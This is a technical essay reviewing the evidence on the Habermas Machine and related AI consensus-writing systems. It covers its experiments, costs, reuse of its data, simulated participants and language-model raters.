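A model could do well in these tests by learning what British people generally like to read, while making little use of the opinions in its prompt. Bakker and colleagues checked for this in the experiment where the software silently left out some people's opinions. Those people's agreement fell by 0.47 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), while their quality ratings fell by 0.10 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.05 to 0.25). The difference between the two drops was statistically significant (p = 0.0036), so the people left out did not simply think the text was worse.

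The effect on dissenters is probably larger than the average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, because that average includes many people whose views were shared by others in their group. When all five people agree, the other four opinions make up for the missing one. But if a group splits four to one and the dissenter's opinion is left out, the model has no sign that anyone objects. Analysts could check this in the existing data by separating the cases where the missing opinion came from the minority.

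The experiment also doesn't show which of the two models tailored the statements to the group, because the figure is for the full system. Even if the writing model's 16 statements reflected little of the group's opinions, the reward model could have picked the one that best suited the members whose opinions it was given. Repeating the comparison on the fine-tuned model's single statements would show how much the writing model contributes.

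Bakker and colleagues also compared the system's statements with opinions that participants had written. People in groups of four rated three of the statements and the other members' opinions; 189 people did this on familiar topics and 186 on new ones. On familiar topics, a participant's average rating was higher for the statements than for the opinions 78% of the time. Participants rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on new ones.

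This comparison favours the model because the instructions asked participants for their own views, not for something that others would accept. The model's statements could also draw on the rater's own opinion, whereas the competing texts were written by other people. In the comparison of favourites, each member could choose a different statement, although the group can only adopt one. A fairer test would ask a person to write a statement that the group could agree on, as the human mediators in the later study did.

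### The test against human mediators

In an experiment with 439 people in 75 groups, participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. Using a regression that accounts for repeated judgments, Tessler and colleagues estimated the probability of preferring the machine's statement at 57.5% (95% confidence interval: 53.5% to 61.4%).

The result counts individual preferences, so it isn't directly comparable to the 2022 system's win rates of over 70%, which are based on group averages. If five members each had an independent 56% chance of preferring the machine's statement, a majority would prefer it in 61% of groups.

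Regression coefficients are easier to compare across the two studies. The machine's advantage over the mediators in endorsement was 0.31, while the 2022 system's total advantage over few-shot prompting on familiar topics was 0.52. The studies used different participants, questions and systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the mediators were stronger competition than a prompted Chinchilla.

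The mediators were trained for the task but were not professionals, although the explainer *habermas machine* calls them untrained. Professional mediators might have done better, but much of their skill lies in talking to the parties, which the experiment did not allow.

Each mediator also submitted one statement, while the reward model selected the machine's statement from 16 candidates, so only the machine's output went through a selection step. Having the reward model select from statements that several people wrote for the same group would have shown how much of the machine's advantage comes from selection.

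Some of the machine's advantage may also come from its prose. Its lead was larger for quality (0.43) than for endorsement (0.31), although the lead in endorsement remained after controlling for length.

The 155 outside judges compared the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less like one person's opinion. Their ratings showed no detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority's view, or how polarising they were.

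The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which the judges rated the machine higher. This may refer to the finding that its statements seemed less like one person's opinion, but readers could take it to mean that the judges found them fairer. With nine comparisons, a few can look significant by chance. Only the result for clarity and information (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for this, since the other three significant results have p-values between 0.02 and 0.04.

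### Why a later account credits the simulated election

In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the voting rule together, was the part of the Habermas Machine most responsible for its highly endorsed statements. This seems to conflict with the 2022 coefficients, in which fine-tuning has the larger share, though differences between the two studies could explain much of the conflict. Tessler and colleagues give no figures for their claim, and the *Science* article leaves the details to its supplement.

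*habermas machine* reports that the 2024 test compared the model with and without fine-tuning, and each version with and without the election. The 2022 study never combined reranking with a prompted model. This omission matters because fine-tuning and reranking partly do the same job. Fine-tuning makes bad statements rarer and reranking discards them, so whichever step a researcher adds first appears to produce most of the improvement.

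The table shows how this could work. Three of the values are the 2022 coefficients for familiar topics, relative to a single few-shot statement. The fourth, for few-shot prompting with reranking, is invented.

| | One statement | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 0 | 0.45 (invented) |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.40 | 0.52 |

If fine-tuning comes first, it adds 0.40 and reranking then adds 0.12. If reranking comes first, it adds 0.45 and fine-tuning then adds 0.07. A researcher could therefore credit either step with most of the gain, depending on which came first. If the missing value were 0.10, however, the conflict between the two studies would remain.

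There is a reason to expect a fairly high value. Reranking gains more when the statements differ more in how well the group would like them. If their appeal is roughly normally distributed, the expected gain from choosing the best of 16 is

gain ≈ 1.77 × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the statements' appeal, ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual appeal, and 1.77 is how many standard deviations the best of 16 random draws lies above the mean, on average. A prompted Chinchilla wrote anything from a full paragraph to "No" and one more sentence, so σ was presumably large. Fine-tuning on well-rated statements makes the output more even, which leaves less for reranking to gain.

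The reward model's predictions may also have improved between the two studies. If the 2,110 people in the later training sample each ranked four statements twice for each of three questions, they supplied about 76,000 pairs, compared with the 10,434 that Bakker and colleagues had after filtering. But the later reward model was much smaller, which could have offset any gain from the extra data.

Some of the gain that the 2022 regression attributes to fine-tuning is also indirectly due to the reward model, which helped select 61% of the final training examples.

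*habermas machine* reproduces one session, on compulsory voting, in which a group judged statements from all four combinations. The full system won the first vote with a statement that the government should encourage people to vote without forcing them, a compromise none of the participants had suggested. After the critiques, the fine-tuned model won without the election. One session isn't enough to show which step matters more, but the revised statements were all very similar, which left little for the election to choose between.

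### Whether fine-tuning still pays

The prompted Chinchilla was a poor proxy for today's chatbots. It was pretrained to predict the next word and had no training in following instructions, so fine-tuning also had to teach it to do the task at all. A current chat model can already write a coherent paragraph on request, so fine-tuning one is unlikely to bring another gain of 0.40.

Tessler and colleagues tested their system against a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern Google model. The 2026 account makes clear that their reward model did better, and *habermas machine* explains that Gemini's task was to predict how people would rank existing statements, not to write new ones. The *Science* article says that the fine-tuned Chinchilla model performed better, which readers can easily take to mean that it wrote better statements. Tessler and colleagues infer from the result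 that fine-tuning a larger model would improve performance further.

The researchers gave Gemini the question and one participant's opinion, then obtained a ranking in two ways. They asked Gemini for one directly, and they also scored each statement by its average log-probability per token, which gives the same order as ranking by perplexity. Using this score assumes that people will like a statement that Gemini would be likely to produce after reading their opinion. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model, which had only 1.4 billion parameters.

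*habermas machine* calls the log-probability method strange and its failure unsurprising. The objection is reasonable, because the score favours predictable wording. A platitude about road safety could outscore a good compromise that uses unusual words. But the objection doesn't apply to the direct rankings, which also lost.

In this test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model from 2024, saw one paragraph by each person and predicted people's preferences less well than a small model trained on thousands of rankings. This result is a reason to collect preference data for a reward model, but it is not evidence for fine-tuning the writing model. It also may not hold for newer general models.

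More recent tests don't fill the gap. Additional experiments in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* use Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to compare a version of the Habermas Machine with the simpler method of keeping the statement with the best perplexity for the worst-off participant. The simpler method scored better at every number of candidates tested. The Habermas version did not clearly improve with more candidates, scoring 15.54 with one and 15.55 with 50 (lower is better).

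This is weak evidence against the simulated election, because the simpler method again had the advantage of choosing statements by the same measure used to judge them. The Habermas Machine's election is meant to find the statement most members prefer, so there is no particular reason to expect it to improve the worst score. Ranking by perplexity also predicted people's preferences poorly in the Gemini test.

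*From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compares ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba as mediators of discussions in Greek. All three models led people to agreement, but Mistral and Jamba needed more attempts than ChatGPT, and their proposals strayed further from what participants had originally said. The study mainly used cosine similarity, which compares numerical encodings of texts to measure how close they are in meaning, but doesn't measure whether people accept a proposal. The study did not include a model trained for the task.

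Some projects have used prompted models without waiting for such a comparison. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes one with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The organisers gave a language model statements that bridged the participants' differences and examples of the desired style. The model extracted the distinct ideas and wrote a clear version of each, keeping the original wording where it could. People then did the checking that a reward model does in the Habermas Machine. Local language experts reviewed the results, and revisions continued until a stakeholder group with members from all sides considered the statements fair.

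There appears to be no published test in which people compare a fine-tuned model's statements with those of a prompted model from 2025 or 2026. Such a test should use questions that divide the groups and include all four combinations of fine-tuning and reranking, since leaving one out caused the difficulty with the 2022 results. Researchers would need about 540 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 56% to 44%, and more in practice because members of a group judge the same texts.

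For now, the evidence favours prompting a current model to write the statements at first, and using the participants' ratings to train a reward model. Fine-tuning the writing model makes more sense if its statements are persistently one-sided or too similar to choose between.

### Whether raters reward vagueness

Builders of a system that seeks agreement need to guard against statements so vague that nobody can object to them. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, warns in its scoring rubric that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. If participants rate such statements highly, every round of training on their ratings will make the model's statements vaguer.

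Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements really win more support. Their measure, DELTA, treats a text as ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits. Raters look at a set of concrete cases and say whether the text permits each one and whether it prohibits it. The two answers are combined into one judgment between 0 and 1. If x̄ is the average judgment for a case, the score for that case is

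d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

and the text's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases.

Suppose a council wants a 20 mph limit on every residential road, and 30 raters consider whether the statement "Speed limits should be sensible" permits this. If they split evenly, x̄ is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum. If the statement is instead "Residential roads should have a 20 mph limit" and 29 of the 30 think it permits the council's limit, the score is only 0.13.

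Human raters would be expensive at this scale, so Dong and colleagues simulated them. GPT-5 invented the cases and a varied set of raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the judgments while playing those raters. For 20 policies on free speech at universities, the researchers also collected judgments from American adults. The simulated and human scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much less well. This is a problem for the approach in *Agora*, where a language model directly scores a statement's clarity and specificity.

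Dong and colleagues then scored the ambiguity of statements from the Habermas Machine experiments, about 70 on each of eight topics. They kept only groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal. As ambiguity increased, fewer people strongly agreed with the statement and more were neutral or agreed only slightly, but the share who disagreed barely changed.

Results from Pol.is are similar. Dong and colleagues examined four public conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In each, the platform's software had identified two opposing groups of voters. The researchers measured how well a statement bridged the groups by the lower of their two agreement rates. Ambiguous statements did not score reliably higher in any of the four conversations.

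These findings are reassuring, but they are correlations. Deep division within a group may cause both a vaguer statement and lower agreement with it. Dong and colleagues ranked the statements within topics, not within groups, so their analysis doesn't rule this out. They also acknowledge that they did not control for length and that nobody has checked the simulated scores against human judgments for the Habermas Machine's statements.

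The study also covered a limited range of statements. The Habermas Machine had learned from texts that people rated as clear and well justified, so it may have produced few pure platitudes. The study compares the machine's more specific statements with its less specific ones, all written for small groups. It doesn't show what would happen if a builder trained a model for endorsement alone or combined the opinions of a thousand people.

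The choice of measure affects how well the ratings protect against vagueness. If vagueness lowers a participant's rating from 7 to 5, the group's average falls, but the participant still counts as agreeing under a rule that includes everyone at 5 or above. This is another reason to keep the quality threshold when selecting training examples by unanimous agreement. The published Habermas Machine data includes quality ratings, so researchers could test whether participants give vague statements lower ones.

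New sessions could also test vagueness directly. After the members accept a statement, the software could show them two or three concrete cases and ask whether the statement permits each one. If all five endorse "Speed limits should be sensible" but disagree about whether it permits the 20 mph limit, their dispute is unresolved, and the builder can leave the statement out of the training set.

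## What each step costs, and cheaper substitutes

Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on their 2022 study and paid participants an average of £15 an hour. They don't break down the total, but builders can work out a rough budget from the number of participants and the time limits in the appendix, then use it to judge how much a smaller model, old data or simulated participants would save.

### What the £46,000 paid for

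The total comes to £14.33 for each of the 3,211 participants, or 57 minutes' pay. Sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour, so participants' pay could account for the whole sum. If the crowdsourcing platform added a 25% commission, the rest would have covered only 46 minutes each. The eleven authors' salaries and the computing for two 70-billion-parameter models must have come from other budgets.

The costs in this table are calculated, on the assumption that everyone earned the average.

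| Group of participants | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ratings kept | 1,028 | £14,700 |
| Training, ratings discarded | 496 | £7,100 |
| Evaluation | 1,687 | £24,200 |
| Total | 3,211 | £46,000 |

More than half of the money went on evaluation. The main comparison with prompted models involved 797 people and cost about £11,400 by the same arithmetic. The rest of the evaluation money went on tests of side questions, such as whether the rule for combining scores matters. A builder who only wants to know whether the trained model beats a prompted one could skip those tests.

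The £21,800 training share comes to £5.63 for each of the 3,880 statements selected for fine-tuning, or £2.09 for each of the 10,434 pairs that trained the reward model. Both figures cover the same spending, because each session supplied both kinds of data.

About a third of the training money went to people who failed the consistency check, so each usable set of ratings cost about £21, not £14. The money wasn't all wasted, because these people's opinions had already gone into the prompts and the other members had rated the resulting statements.

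The paper gives no price for computing. In the second round, the model wrote 48 candidates for each group and question, which would be about 6,000 words at the Habermas Machine's average length. A current commercial model could probably write them for much less than the £18 that the five participants earned for working on the question. Fine-tuning a large model is a separate expense, most of which a builder can avoid by training only a reward model.

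### Where the time goes

For each question, participants had five minutes to write, waited up to two minutes for the model and had about six minutes to rate six candidates. That is about 13 minutes per question, or 52 for a session of four questions. Participants were paid for 57 minutes on average, which leaves about five for the instructions and the comprehension test.

| Phase | Minutes over four questions | Pay per person (calculated) |
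|---|---|---|
| Writing opinions | 20 | £5 |
| Waiting for candidates | up to 8 | up to £2 |
| Rating candidates | 24 | £6 |

These are upper limits, and groups that finished early would have moved on sooner. The instructions in the appendix mention five questions, which would take 65 minutes at these limits, but those instructions may come from a different version of the session.

Waiting time is the easiest to cut. If the model always responded in 20 seconds, the shortest wait Bakker and colleagues report, each participant would save nearly seven minutes per session, worth about £1.67.

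Showing each candidate only once could save more time. If the second showing takes up half the rating time, dropping it cuts each question from 13 minutes to 10, and a fifth question fits into the same session. The real saving is probably smaller, because people read more slowly the first time. The builder would also lose the consistency check. Repeating only two of the six candidates for each question is a compromise that cuts the session to about 44 minutes. It leaves eight repeated statements per person instead of 24, so the check would be less precise and would wrongly fail more people who rated carefully.

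Larger groups make fine-tuning examples more expensive because more people have to read the same six statements, but larger groups are also more likely to include a dissenter. The next table shows both effects, assuming 30% of the population takes the minority side and each person earns £3.58 per question.

| Group size | Pay per question | Chance of having both views | Pay per divided group |
|---|---|---|---|
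| 3 | £10.70 | 63% | £17 |
| 5 | £17.90 | 83% | £22 |
| 10 | £35.80 | 97% | £37 |

By this measure, groups of three are the cheapest source of disagreement. But they can't provide examples of reconciling five opinions, while a group of five can also provide examples with three or four if the software leaves some opinions out. Each statement also gets more ratings in a larger group, so its average quality score depends less on any one person.

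Larger groups also waste more time, because everyone waits for the slowest writer. If each person has a 10% chance of using the full five minutes, a group of five will wait that long 41% of the time and a group of ten 65% of the time.

Collecting critiques makes each question take longer. Tessler and colleagues report about 15 minutes per question and three questions in an hour. Gudiño-Rosero, who reuses data from a 2023 UK experiment with the same stages, gives about 20 minutes per question, which matches three questions in an hour. At 20 minutes per question and £15 an hour, a group of five would cost £25 per question, about 40% more than in the earlier study.

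Adding critiques barely changes the cost per rated statement, because the extra money buys revisions as well as first drafts. If each group rates four first drafts and four revisions, each statement costs £3.13, compared with £2.98 if each group rates six drafts without critiques.

### Why collection stopped after two rounds

Bakker and colleagues stopped after the second round because costs were high and the improvement was small. That round increased the number of pairs in the reward model's training data by 57% but raised the model's accuracy on pairs by only about one percentage point.

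The paper doesn't report how many people took part in each round. The second round cost about £7,900 if cost was proportional to the number of pairs, or about £13,300 if it was proportional to the number of fine-tuning examples. Either is a high price for one point of accuracy, although the money also paid for more examples for the writing model.

To see what a point is worth, suppose that accuracy rose from 70% to 71%. (The starting figure is invented.) If predicted and actual appeal are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, then

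accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

so ρ rises from 0.588 to 0.613. The gain from picking the best of 16 candidates, 1.77 × ρ × σ, then rises from 1.04σ to 1.08σ, where σ is again the spread in their appeal.

Generating 32 candidates instead of 16 would help more, raising the factor from 1.77 to 2.07 and the gain to 1.22σ, even with the less accurate reward model. The extra candidates need computing time but no participants. The estimate is optimistic because it treats the candidates as independent, and many of them may be near-copies. Having more candidates also makes it more likely that the reward model will badly overrate one of them. Still, a builder should try generating more candidates before paying for another round of ratings.

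The case for stopping is weaker for the writing model. Its perplexity improved in both rounds, and no participants compared the first fine-tuned model's statements with the second's. A builder could include the earlier model's statements in the final evaluation to find out whether the last round was worthwhile.

The builder can also estimate the value of another round before paying for it, by training one reward model on a random half of the groups and another on all of them, then comparing their accuracy on the same held-out questions. If the second model is only slightly more accurate, doubling the data again probably won't help much either. This assumes the next round would bring more data of the same kind. If the existing groups rarely disagreed, a smaller batch from more divided groups could be worth more than the comparison suggests.

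### A small model trained on a large model's data

Bakker and colleagues also repeated the training with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the size of Chinchilla. They trained it on the statements and ratings from the large model's sessions, so they didn't need to collect new data for it. A reward model of the same size reranked its candidate statements.

In a test with 224 participants, the large system beat the small one in 59.4% of comparisons (95% confidence interval: 53.7% to 64.7%). The comparisons used group averages, so individual members probably preferred the large system by a smaller margin.

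The small system also beat the large model without fine-tuning, winning 75.2% of comparisons against few-shot prompting and 75.9% against zero-shot prompting. With these models, the training data mattered more than size. But the result depended on starting with a large model. Prompting worked less well with the small model, and Bakker and colleagues suspect that running the whole procedure with it would have required more data.

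One suggestion is a hybrid in which a large prompted model writes the first statements and a smaller model learns from the ones people like. A builder today can use a commercial model during data collection and train a small open model on the results, if the commercial model's terms allow it. The small model can then run on the organiser's own computers, so participants' political opinions don't have to go to an outside company.

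The experiment shrank the writing model and the reward model together, so we can't tell which change caused the loss. The Habermas Machine pairs a large writing model with a small reward model, but nobody seems to have tested a small writing model with a large reward model, or given the small writing model more attempts. Compute is roughly proportional to model size, so a small model could write several hundred candidates with the compute the large one needs for 16. Whether that would make up for weaker writing depends on how often the small model produces a good compromise.

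### Reusing released data

The cheapest way to get ratings is to reuse existing ones. Tessler and colleagues have released their questions and the human feedback they used for training and evaluation. They paid participants above the living wage but don't give the rate. At £15 per person for a one-hour session, paying the 2,473 people in the training data would have cost about £37,000.

The release is on GitHub and Zenodo, and other people have made copies. One copy, *Habermas Machine Dataset*, lists four files: comparisons between candidates, final preference rankings, ratings of position statements, and survey responses from each round. It refers readers to the original publication or the authors for the licence. A builder should download the original release and check its terms, especially for commercial use.

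This data is enough to train a first reward model, because it pairs people's opinions with their preferences between statements. It is less useful for judging a new writing model, because the original participants rated statements from Chinchilla and aren't available to rate new ones. A reward model trained on their preferences may inaccurately score a current model's longer or more polished statements. The opinions are also from the UK in 2023, so some of the arguments will be out of date.

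A builder could therefore start with the released data and pay for a small new sample. At the 2022 rates, 40 groups of five would cost about £2,900. If each group rated six of the new model's statements on each of four questions, the builder would have ratings for 960 statements. If the reward model predicts these ratings about as well as it predicts the old ones, the builder has little reason to collect another large dataset.

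Some research needs no new participants. To simulate attacks on consensus statements, Gudiño-Rosero started with 462 prompts, each containing a policy question and three to six opinions. The study kept the 301 whose questions could be answered with yes, no or unsure, then made 20 variants of each, for a total of 6,020. The original participants didn't have to rate anything, because the study examines how a model's output changes when its input changes. The selection excluded trade-off questions, such as whether to build more schools or more hospitals. Those are worth keeping when the data is reused to train a consensus writer, since real groups often have to divide a budget.

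OpenAI has also released preference data on contested questions, but it fits the task less well. About 1,000 people ranked sets of four chatbot answers, first by their own preference and then by what would be best for the world, and explained their rankings. The dataset has about 17 assessments for each of 1,078 prompts. The answers to each prompt take clearly different stances, which is necessary for training a reward model.

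However, the raters didn't write down their own opinions before they saw the answers. Their explanations can't replace those opinions, because they discuss the answers and so reveal the ranking. A reward model trained on them could learn to copy the preference from the explanation instead of predicting it.

The raters were also judging how a chatbot should behave. On whether people should stop eating beef, 13 of 14 raters gave first place (one of them in a tie) to an answer that left the decision to the individual. Such an answer may suit a chatbot, but it would not help a group that has to decide whether to tax meat. Builders can still borrow the idea of asking a model for candidates with different stances instead of relying on random sampling.

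### Simulated participants

A language model can also play the participants, writing an opinion in the character of a pensioner or a lorry driver and then rating candidate statements from that person's point of view. Thousands of simulated sessions would cost less than a few dozen real ones. But the data is useful only if simulated people accept and reject statements as real people would.

Shao (2026) tested something close to this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, using recorded human discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. For each of 100 groups, Shao created one agent per participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle, and Shao counted how often all members of a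 group ended with the same answer.

The main model, a version of DeepSeek, ran in an ordinary chat mode and in a reasoning mode. In both modes it agreed far more often than people did, and the size of the gap depended on how Shao treated people who participated little.

| Human groups compared | Full consensus among people | Excess in chat mode | Excess in reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone posted a message (45 groups) | 51.1% | 34.1 points | 44.4 points |
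| Only submitted answers count (98 groups) | 52.0% | 34.0 points | 43.9 points |
| Silent members keep their last answer (100 groups) | 24.0% | 62.0 points | 72.0 points |

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. This exaggerates the difference in the last row, where a single silent person with an old answer can prevent a consensus. Shao planned that comparison in advance and added the other two after seeing the results. The added comparisons are fairer and make the gap smaller, so adding them late isn't suspicious.

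The agents often abandoned their starting views. Only 34.6% of final answers in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode matched the answer the agent received at the start. This is the most worrying result for training data, because an agent playing an opponent of lower speed limits could drift towards the model's own view and give a high rating to a statement that the real person would reject. A reward model trained on such ratings would overestimate how much dissenters approve of a statement.

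Keeping the agents apart helps mainly in chat mode. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other, full consensus fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode, presumably because each agent worked out the same answer alone. Group members in the consensus studies never talk to each other either, so private sessions would remove much of the pressure to conform, but not a model's tendency to replace an assigned view with its own.

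When Shao replaced the usual letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. This suggests that the agents weren't simply better at the puzzle.

These figures can't be used to correct opinion data, because political questions usually lack the correct solution that a logic puzzle has. Shao mentions a subjective task on which the agents agreed too little. Most of the results come from one model, although a smaller model from another developer, Qwen3-14B, also reached full consensus more often than people did (65.7% of groups, compared with 24.0% in the last row of the table). It is safest to treat a simulated group's rate of agreement as weak evidence of a real group's until someone has compared the two on the same questions.

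Simulated participants are still useful for testing the software before recruitment begins, because these tests don't require realistic ratings. They can reveal a broken waiting page, a prompt that drops the fifth opinion, or a model that copies the longest paragraph. A builder can also include a persona that rejects every compromise to see what the software does when no statement is acceptable to everyone.

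### Language models as raters

A more limited substitute keeps the real participants' opinions and uses a model only to predict their ratings. The direct evidence is discouraging but dates from 2024, when a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than the small reward model in the test that *habermas machine* describes. No one appears to have published the same test with a model from 2025 or 2026.

Newer models have had mixed results on related tasks. In Dong and colleagues' 2026 study of ambiguity, simulated raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with real people's scores. Agreement is probably harder to predict than ambiguity, because it depends on what a particular person wants as well as what the text says.

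Even an imperfect AI rater can reduce the cost of an evaluation if people rate some of the same statements. The builder takes the AI's average over all the statements and corrects it by the average difference on the shared ones:

corrected average = AI average + average of (human rating − AI rating)

Suppose the AI gives 1,000 statements an average agreement rating of 5.6. People also rate 100 of those statements, and their average is 4.9, while the AI's average on the same 100 is 5.5. The AI's average is 0.6 higher than people's, so we subtract 0.6 from 5.6 to get a corrected average of 5.0 for all 1,000 statements.

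How much this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the AI's ratings and people's. If AI ratings are plentiful and the correction weights them optimally, the number of human ratings needed for the same precision falls to 1 − ρ² of the original. A correlation of 0.48 would save 23% of the human ratings, and 0.9 would save 81%. A builder should also make the correction separately for supporters and opponents of each proposal. Otherwise, an AI that overrates agreement among dissenters and underrates it among the majority could look accurate on average.

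The correction doesn't work for training data, where each wrong rating goes directly into a pair or decides whether a statement becomes an example. If an AI rater is useful there, it is probably for scoring quality. In the 2022 study, people's quality ratings barely depended on whether the model had seen their opinion, so predicting them should require knowing less about each person. Participants would then give one score per candidate instead of two, and could use the time saved to rate more candidates.

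A builder can test AI quality ratings on the released Habermas Machine data before recruiting anyone. The AI scores the quality of statements that people have already rated, and the builder checks whether those scores would select mostly the same statements for fine-tuning. Statements that take the minority's side need the closest check, because an AI rater that gives higher scores to a balanced tone could remove them from the training set even when people thought they were well argued.
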